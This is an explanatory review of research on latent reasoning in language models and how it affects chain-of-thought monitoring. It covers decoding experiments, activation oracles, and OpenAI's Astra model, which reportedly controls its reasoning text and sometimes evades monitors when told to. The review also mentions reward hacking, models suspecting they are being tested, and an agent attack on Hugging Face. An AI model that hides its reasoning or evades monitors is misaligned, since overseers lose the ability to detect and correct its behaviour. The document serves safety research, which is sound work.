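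Latent models had nevertheless scored higher on ProsQA than models trained to answer immediately. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could use the same weights to answer immediately, reason in text or reason in vectors. On the logic problems, Coconut models trained this way did no better with latent steps than without them, and the CODI models' scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The earlier advantage therefore probably came from training on written solutions. On grade-school mathematics, however, the models needed some of their latent steps.

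Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a similar difference between tasks when they removed the latent thoughts from models based on GPT-2. They also trained a control model on the same schedule as Coconut, but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so it never fed a hidden state back as input. The table shows accuracy with and without the thoughts.

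| Model | ProsQA, with | ProsQA, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's thoughts clearly contribute to its arithmetic but add almost nothing on ProsQA. The version with mixed stages did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, possibly because it had more practice during training with fewer of them.

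Aswal and colleagues object to sorting thoughts into "used" and "unused". They found the directions in each thought that most affected the model's training loss and amplified them up to 100-fold. On ProsQA, strongly amplifying these directions changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random ones. The thoughts could therefore influence the answer, even though removing them made no difference. This is a fair correction, but the effect of amplifying a direction 100-fold is weak evidence of how much the model relies on it in normal use.

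### Losing track of the reasoning path

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* tests latent models by editing the question. Each ProsQA problem offers two possible answers. For 405 of the 500 test problems, a program could change one relationship so that the right answer switched from A to B. The researchers then measured how often a model that had correctly answered A switched to B:

$$\text{responsiveness}=\Pr\big(\text{answers B after the edit}\mid\text{answered A before it}\big)$$

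With GPT-2, responsiveness was 72.5% for readable reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for a model trained to answer immediately. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the low scores suggest that something the edit didn't change was steering these models toward A. The edits didn't confuse the models in general, since late in training, accuracy on the same 345 problems was 96.8% after edits that preserved the answer and 20.9% after edits that changed it.

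Coconut was more responsive earlier in its training, which replaces one written step at a time. Between the second and third stages, responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, while accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. The fall was largest for problems with three reasoning steps, which had just lost their last written step. When the researchers delayed the third stage by six epochs (passes through the training data), the fall also came six epochs later, which is good evidence that removing the text caused it.

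Some of the loss was reversible. In a shortened version of the training, the researchers made each latent vector predict the start of the concept that the missing written step would have reached, and final responsiveness rose from 10% to 30%. When they also trained the model on examples that still contained written steps, it was 96% accurate on the original problems, compared with 76% for readable reasoning, but its responsiveness was only 28%. Its responsiveness reached 56% when the model took two latent steps and wrote out the rest.

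A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have preferred the latent models, even though they were much less likely to update their answers when the facts changed. Responding often to such edits doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning either, because a model using a shortcut could happen to respond to them too.

ProsQA may make shortcuts unusually easy, since it has only two options per question. The researchers trained Coconut on two versions of the same mathematics problems. As training went on, replacing the model's latent vectors with noise changed more and more answers when it had to produce a number, but fewer and fewer when it had to choose between two numbers. Whether latent steps affect the answer seems to depend heavily on whether the model can get the answer without them.

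### Recovering the expected solution

Where latent steps do matter, researchers can often find the numbers of a correct solution in them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe treated each latent vector as if the model were about to write a word from it, and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find the total time. The known solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's version of GPT-2, 30 was the top token at one latent position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last.

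To check this at scale, they used a program that searches backward from the answer. For 70, it looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for the numbers that produce each of those. It counts the solution as found if every number appears before the result it contributes to.

For correctly answered problems, the search found the original solution in Coconut's GPT-2 vectors 54% of the time. This rose to 65% when the researchers accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when the program could also use numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65–71% with numbers from the question but only 8–17% without them, because their vectors mostly contained results and not the numbers that went into them. For wrongly answered problems, the search succeeded 24–36% of the time. As a check, the researchers searched for five unrelated solutions of the same length and found at least one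 in only 2–8% of cases.

Knowing the solution makes this much easier. The program only has to check that certain numbers appear in a possible order. It doesn't check whether the model added or multiplied, because the vectors rarely show the operation. Someone who saw only the number 40 wouldn't know whether it came from 5 × 8 or 30 + 10, both of which the problem allows.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need a known solution. It takes the highest-scoring whole number at each position, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If Carmen solves nine sudokus instead of eight, the 40 should become 45 if it came from 5 × 8, but stay at 40 if it came from 30 + 10. Each candidate step gets three such tests. For Coconut's GPT-2 model, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass only one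 test, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. It found solutions much less often for wrong answers, and the rate for correct ones fell by up to 49 points in the larger Llama version of Coconut.

The method used only 460 problems with suitable numbers. It also shows that the vector depends on the question, but not that the answer depends on the vector. An earlier experiment on a CODI version of Llama tested whether the answer does, using problems with two intermediate results, which appeared in the third and fifth latent vectors. Replacing these vectors with averages from other problems left accuracy unchanged when those problems had the same intermediate results, and lowered it when they had different ones. Replacing only the fifth vector sometimes changed the answer to the one implied by the new number, much more often than using a random vector did. This is evidence that the model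 calculates with the intermediate results that researchers can read from its vectors, though only for problems from the 20 fixed templates used in the experiment.

### Patterns that appear without latent reasoning

Aswal and colleagues urge caution about such readings because they found similar patterns in models that don't reason in latent vectors. Their control model without feedback contained correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI, though it solved far fewer arithmetic problems (26.4% versus 41.8%). A GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning also showed CODI's apparent alternation between steps.

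The evidence for latent search on ProsQA has the same problem. Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's thoughts as holding several paths open and gradually concentrating on the right one, but the control without feedback showed the same pattern. When Aswal and colleagues mixed up Coconut's training stages, the pattern reversed, although the model still fed its vectors back. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training more than from latent reasoning.

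These results don't contradict Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main finding that the expected numbers are often in the vectors and that, on arithmetic, the vectors often affect the answer. But finding a readable pattern doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues call latent thoughts "hidden computation, not hidden explanation" and warn of false interpretability, where researchers find a convincing account in a vector that had little effect on the answer and so supply the fabricated rationale themselves.

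### Is one vector easier to read than many sentences?

iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* makes two arguments for latent reasoning that assume good interpretability tools. One is that models can control what they write in a chain of thought but probably have less control over how a tool will interpret their vectors. The other is the compression argument, that a few dense vectors are easier to interpret than many tokens. The author still leans toward thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

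The decoding experiments give little support to the compression argument. CODI replaces about 25 tokens of equations with six vectors. The equations show the numbers, operations and results, but decoding the vectors usually recovers only the results. In CODI's Llama version, the ten highest-scoring tokens also leave out much of the probability. Covering 90% of it would take about 5,000 tokens for a typical problem, compared with ten for other models in the study.

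Translating the vectors into sentences makes the reasoning long again. A translator developed at Anthropic, described below, writes about 500 tokens for each vector. At that rate, an overseer would have to read 3,000 tokens to understand CODI's six vectors, or 120 times as much text as the equations they replaced. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that translator works on ordinary models and tries to describe everything in a vector. If a future model put several pages of reasoning into each vector, reading 500 tokens instead might save the overseer time. But nobody has shown that translators could reliably separate the ideas in such a vector.

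An attempt to build a translator for CODI's vectors, described on iter.ca, produced interpretations that were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the translator would reply with the final answer, such as 72. Its training tasks had all involved the final answer in some way, so it had apparently learned to predict little else.

### When the translator invents the explanation

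Training a good translator requires vectors paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows the correct description of a latent thought. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) says continuous thoughts have "no inherent textual interpretation". Developers therefore have to reward the translator for something other than correctness.

SIM-CoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, rewards its extra network for writing the expected text. *VITAL* (2026), which applies latent reasoning to medical images, likewise compares its text decoder's sentences with reference explanations for 9,582 latent steps and treats similarity as evidence that the decoder recovers meaningful information.

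This could bring fabrication back. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because a label on the X-ray shows that it came from an intensive care unit. The latent vector contains the diagnosis, and the decoder has learned that explanations of pneumonia usually mention a shadow in the lung. The decoder writes about a shadow and gets a high score for matching the expected explanation, even if the model never used the shadow to make the diagnosis. Scoring a written trace on how it looks has the same weakness.

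A decoder can also make a thought look better than it is. FLaRe's decoder can correct a slightly wrong code, so its text may reach the right answer when the model's direct answer is wrong. Still, Ouali and colleagues report that FLaRe's answers follow its decoded reasoning more closely than earlier latent methods' answers follow theirs. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), the decoder has its own weights, and its text never goes back into the reasoning. The text therefore can't disturb the reasoning, but deleting or falsifying it wouldn't change the reasoning either.

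Activation oracles are more flexible. These are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that they are hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. The oracle may then make a reasonable guess about what a model would think instead of reporting what the activation contains.

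Oracles also give little warning when they are guessing. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), they answer in plain text with no sign of certainty, and one evaluation on safety tasks found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle was given a film description with three errors. It flagged three statements and caught two of the errors. Asking the original model follow-up questions worked about as well.

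### Rewarding a translation for rebuilding the vector

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid rewarding plausibility directly. One model describes an activation **h** in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the words alone. The closer the rebuilt vector **ĥ** is to the original, the higher the reward. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

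$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf h-\bar{\mathbf h}\rVert^2}$$

Here **h̄** is the average activation, so always guessing **h̄** scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Some translations passed a causal test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, the translation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the translation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though the method worked only about half the time.

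But the translators also make many false statements. Training starts by having the translator imitate another Claude model's plausible guesses about what a model reading the text might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat during later training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives their figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were accurate. Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check than claims about its input, so their accuracy is unknown.

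*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests what happens if the starting descriptions are false. It first trains a translator for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on nonsense that Claude was asked to write about each text. After the full training, this translator explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from honest guesses, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were accurate. Accuracy was also low for the translator that started from honest guesses, at 7.6%, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

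Very different explanations earned almost the same reward here. Part of the reason may be that even the nonsense explanations usually included the correct last word of the text, which helps a lot with rebuilding the vector. The second model may also have learned to decode patterns in the false claims. Training did remove useless additions, such as a demand that Carthage be destroyed. The Qwen translators were much less accurate than Anthropic's, and the result may not hold for larger models, but it shows that a translation can preserve most of a vector's information without being true.

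If developers then trained the reasoning model to produce vectors with acceptable translations, they would recreate the original incentive, because the model could earn a higher reward by changing how its thoughts translate instead of what it does. Keeping the translator out of training would avoid this, just as hiding a readable trace from the grader does.

### Detecting an influence without translating it

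Overseers don't always need a full translation of a model's latent reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tried to detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer. They compared 1-billion-parameter Llama models that reasoned in text, used one of two latent reasoning methods (CODI or SIM-CoT), or didn't reason before answering. The hint was a user's suggestion of the right answer, and the researchers first trained the models to exploit such suggestions.

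Probes on the model's activations at the answer worked most consistently, whichever way the model reasoned. On mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning could do as well, because the equations often didn't lead to the hinted answer. These monitors were less useful on commonsense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. A monitor trained on translated latent thoughts also did well on mathematics but not on commonsense questions.

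Latent reasoning is thus not always harder to monitor, at least for a known problem. The probes learned from labeled examples of models relying on hints, and an overseer wouldn't have such examples for unanticipated misbehavior. A person reading a chain of thought can notice something unexpected. Probes also work on models that reason in text, so they aren't a reason to give up readable reasoning.

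The same goes for translators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs on ordinary Claude models and looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The translations showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote about its suspicion. On an evaluation about blackmail, the written text revealed the suspicion more often, partly because the researchers translated only 50 tokens of each response. An overseer who read both the translations and the written text would have caught more than one who read only one of them.

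### Small models with written solutions to learn from

Nearly all direct tests of latent steps use GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama, with about six latent vectors and narrow training tasks. Larger models might rely more on latent steps when a problem is too hard to solve in one pass, but they might also have learned more shortcuts.

The good decoding results may not carry over to other models either. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors contain the numbers a person would expect. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that reading vectors as words may fail on models that develop latent reasoning with less influence from language. Looped models don't need worked solutions, so they are one way to test this. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that looped models, including the one by Geiping and colleagues, have internal representations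 that researchers can put into words, but that access to these representations differs between designs.

A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in vectors on hard problems would test the claim better. Its latent steps might affect its answers far more than Coconut's do on ProsQA, and so be more faithful in that sense. They might also be much harder to read, because the training wouldn't require them to match the steps a person would write.

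## What frontier developers chose, and what it did to monitoring

Most published tests of latent reasoning use small models, but the companies that build the largest models also have to decide how much reasoning to keep in words. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reportedly does more of its reasoning latently than earlier models did. The reasons on record for its design are cost and performance, not avoiding fabricated explanations.

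### The case for reading the chain of thought

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations published a position paper on monitorability. They say that models that think in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, because overseers can check the text for the intent to misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues concede that CoT monitoring, like every other known oversight method, misses some misbehavior. They recommend investing in it alongside existing methods and warn that it may be fragile.

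In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), lead author Tomek Korbak gave two reasons why monitoring works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. Korbak also listed four threats to monitoring: drift away from readable English, direct training pressure on the reasoning text, indirect training pressure on it, and a move by developers to latent reasoning.

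Both reasons depend on limits in what models can do, so they could stop holding as models improve. Korbak therefore recommended measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and deployment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made much the same recommendation in an issue brief and warned that commercial pressure could take away this way of observing a model's reasoning. It also acknowledged that process supervision might be the right approach even if it made the CoT harder to monitor.

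In December 2025, OpenAI published measurements that supported the paper's case. In almost every setting it studied, a monitor that read the CoT did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three kinds of test behind this result. One changes something in the task and asks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behavior. Another asks whether the monitor can tell how the model went about the task, and the last asks whether it can detect some property of the result. The score multiplies two rates:

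$$\text{g-mean}^2=\Pr(\text{flagged}\mid\text{present})\times\Pr(\text{not flagged}\mid\text{absent})$$

A monitor that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every trace scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not make monitoring meaningfully harder. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger model reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but the smaller model needed more computing power to answer. A developer that wants readable reasoning may therefore have to pay more for each query, which gives it a financial reason to prefer models that write less.

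### Early tests of control over the text

OpenAI tested the second of Korbak's reasons in its March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the CoT, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model's controllability score is the share of its traces that comply.

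All 13 models scored low, between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the CoT that they were failing to follow the instructions and then kept failing, so they hadn't misunderstood them. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference version of the work, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions like reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

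Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it promised to report them in the system cards of future frontier models. The test is also only a proxy, because writing in lowercase on request is quite different from concealing a plan, and a model might be better at one than the other.

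The low scores also didn't hold for every frontier model. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its CoT, more than any model current at the time. Nobody had noticed because CoT-Control didn't exist when the model came out. One reply called Gemini 3.1 Pro an outlier in several ways, but Cheng reported that even weaker Gemini models generally had more control than OpenAI's. The March results were therefore good news about the models OpenAI tested, but weaker evidence about reasoning models in general.

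### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

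Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about CoT monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 couldn't reason far without writing something down, so a model at most twice as deep should still need to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

If the figure is right, Astra is far from neuralese. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same post.

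According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that in signing the 2025 paper, both had asked developers to report on exactly this.

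OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, lists a decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important things to know about the launch. Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk might therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

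The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's blunter description of a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability, with Astra scoring significantly lower than Sol "across most output token lengths". Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, but if Astra had scored lower only because it wrote less, the gap should have mostly disappeared between outputs of similar length.

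Controllability rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast. Sol's score was already close to the highest in the March study. In six months, OpenAI's models went from rarely following instructions about their reasoning to following them more often than not, a change that OpenAI had described in March as an early warning sign.

It isn't clear how much recurrent depth contributed to the decline in monitorability. OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to it. According to Sify, the company says Astra is less monitorable than Sol because it is better at controlling its own CoT. Running layers twice could plausibly help a model do more without writing, but it is less clear why it would make a model better at avoiding a given word. People outside OpenAI would need a version of Astra without the loops to separate these effects.

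### Why OpenAI might have chosen it

Journalists have reported the same reasons for Astra's design that builders of latent reasoning systems usually give. Hashim explains that recurrent depth is commercially valuable because a company can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Fortune also presented the architecture as more efficient. OpenAI may have had other reasons that it hasn't made public. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trains its models to reason, but doesn't explain the architecture.

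Three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's approach to safety. Pachocki writes that if training rewards the outcome of the reasoning and leaves the reasoning itself unsupervised, the model has no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas or goals in it. *An Alien Mind* therefore addresses the incentive behind the argument that latent reasoning avoids fabricated explanations, though it doesn't propose latent reasoning for that purpose or discuss recurrent depth.

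OpenAI took the danger of grading a model's thoughts seriously from the start, so it kept the reasoning as text but kept graders away from it. When it released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the chain of thought (CoT) from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to protect the CoT from pressure in the long term, since a company will want to polish any text that customers see. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

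This is close to the option of ungraded text that removes the direct reward for a good-looking trace. It hasn't worked perfectly, as the accidental exposure of CoTs to graders at OpenAI shows. Pachocki also says that the company's "ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", and gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the line between what they grade and what they leave alone.
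- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The first cause supports part of the claim about fabrication. Graders can influence the reasoning even at a company that tries to prevent it, and this pressure probably grows as agents spend more time communicating. But a latent reasoner would also have to send messages and call tools, and developers would have to supervise those messages and calls too.

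Pachocki's proposed remedies include a better understanding of how different training objectives and uses of computing power interact, and monitors that combine the chain of thought with the network's activations. He doesn't propose giving up the text.

### What makes a model harder to monitor

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of how several stages of a model's development affect two proxies for monitorability. These proxies correspond closely to Korbak's two reasons. No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning, so it shows how much the model needs written reasoning. CoT controllability, the kind of ability that CoT-Control tests, is how well the model can shape the reasoning it writes.

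The study expresses no-CoT capability as a time horizon, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Without writing out its reasoning, a model with a no-CoT horizon of ten minutes can do tasks that take people about ten minutes.

OpenAI examined four influences on these proxies. Lower base-model perplexity, meaning better text prediction before any further training, improves no-CoT reasoning, as do some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase CoT controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as companies scale toward more intelligent systems.

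The result about architecture bears most directly on latent reasoning. It gives some evidence for the concern about recurrent depth, because a design that lets a model compute more before it writes can reduce its need for text. A company can therefore move some of the reasoning out of the text without feeding a continuous thought back as input.

The result about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, in which more of this training made the OLMo model much less controllable, but both can be true. OLMo is a small model trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about style earns no reward. Frontier models train on a far wider range of tasks, many of which reward following the user's instructions exactly, and that habit could carry over to the CoT. If so, the increase in controllability is a kind of spillover from rewards for following instructions rather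 than from rewards for appearance.

Training on model-generated data is getting harder to avoid because models write a growing share of the text available for training. Some of that text is other models' reasoning. A model trained on a lot of it may learn how such reasoning usually looks and how to vary it, although the study's summary doesn't identify a specific mechanism.

None of the four influences involves a grader favoring a certain style of reasoning, so a developer's models could become harder to monitor even if no grader ever saw the CoT.

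### The argument about perplexity

Log-perplexity measures how surprised a model is, on average, by each token *x_t* of a text with *N* tokens:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that better base-model perplexity consistently goes with more no-CoT capability in the finished model. The post argues that better perplexity therefore makes models harder to monitor through their CoTs, and that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect.

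Pretraining encourages hidden reasoning even if no one intends it to. Suppose a web page says "the 12th prime number is 37" and shows no working. To predict "37", a model has to recall the answer or work it out inside the network, without writing out any steps. Pretraining rewards it for doing so every time such a sentence comes up, so a model that gets better at predicting text will get better at many small calculations like this.

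Most of the evidence linking lower perplexity to no-CoT capability is correlational. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so many other measures would probably correlate with no-CoT capability too. But OpenAI's study also describes lower perplexity as improving no-CoT reasoning, and the mechanism is plausible enough that the link is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Perplexity has also been falling much faster since early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year. The sample is code, so the trend for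 other text could differ. But if no-CoT capability follows the same curve, readable reasoning could lose its value to overseers considerably sooner than the trend up to 2025 suggested.

The argument matters for policy because Pachocki argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Whether this would help or hurt monitoring depends on how developers use it. A limit on how low perplexity may go would also slow the growth of no-CoT capability, while a published score that companies compete to improve would speed it up, which is the "hillclimbing" in draganover's title. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

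### Findings from outside the companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, has reached similar conclusions. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. The institute then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2, 2026) reports that several of them are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

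AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include evidence from a system's actions and outputs as well as its CoT.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives some of the report's figures. AISI measured no-CoT capability with mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

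A jump of this size makes Pachocki's point about depth less reassuring. If Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023, depth alone probably can't explain the jump. Much of the gain must come from more useful computation in each layer, as the perplexity argument would predict. Limiting only a model's depth would not guarantee that its reasoning stayed in words.

AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, which fits the earlier finding that models control their reasoning less well as it gets longer. As 凤凰网科技 notes, the result applies to tests with explicit instructions, and the report has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

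The CoT should therefore remain most informative on long, difficult tasks. An overseer also has the most to learn from it on these tasks, since a model needs many steps to plan and carry out something complicated. But models can do a growing range of tasks without text, and 40 minutes of a good student's work is already enough for some tasks that an overseer would want to know about.

### What an imperfect trace is still worth

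Developers have caught a good deal of misbehavior by reading models' chains of thought (CoT), even though that reasoning can be unfaithful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI already uses CoT monitoring to detect reward hacking, and Gizmodo reports that the company says this monitoring has helped researchers reduce misaligned behavior. Hashim says many people think OpenAI could have stopped its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, much sooner with better CoT monitoring. Even in Google's small training run with a grader that could see the model's thoughts, the model was still mentioning almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

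A trace that admits to cheating is strong evidence of cheating, however often other traces leave it out. Greater control over the text mostly weakens the opposite inference, from a clean trace to good behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, the trace reveals a share *r* of those, and honest runs always look clean. Then

$$\Pr(\text{misbehavior}\mid\text{clean trace})=\frac{p\,(1-r)}{1-p\,r}$$

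If *p* is 2%, a clean trace lowers the chance of misbehavior to about 0.2% when traces reveal 90% of it, but only to about 0.8% when they reveal 60%. In the second case, overseers still catch most misbehavior, but a run that looks fine is about four times as likely to involve some. With no text to read, the chance stays at 2% unless some other method lowers it.

This makes some of the good news about Astra hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol, according to OpenAI. Astra may well behave better, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the CoT, a model whose CoT reveals less would get fewer flags for the same behavior. On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that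 readers should weigh it together with the limits of monitoring.

A model that can control its reasoning text may still write freely if it has no reason to hide anything, and Astra's worst results came from tests in which researchers told it to avoid its monitors. But overseers rely on monitoring most when they aren't sure what a model's goals are. A clean trace was reassuring whatever those goals were when models couldn't control their reasoning, but now it is reassuring only to someone who already has some grounds for trusting the model.

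The decline may be partly reversible. The mutual-information training in *Monitorability Is Trainable* made traces more informative in every deliberately degraded model it was tested on, though the paper doesn't show that it works on a model like Astra. A developer could also accept the extra cost of running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, but that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit models without relying on the CoT.
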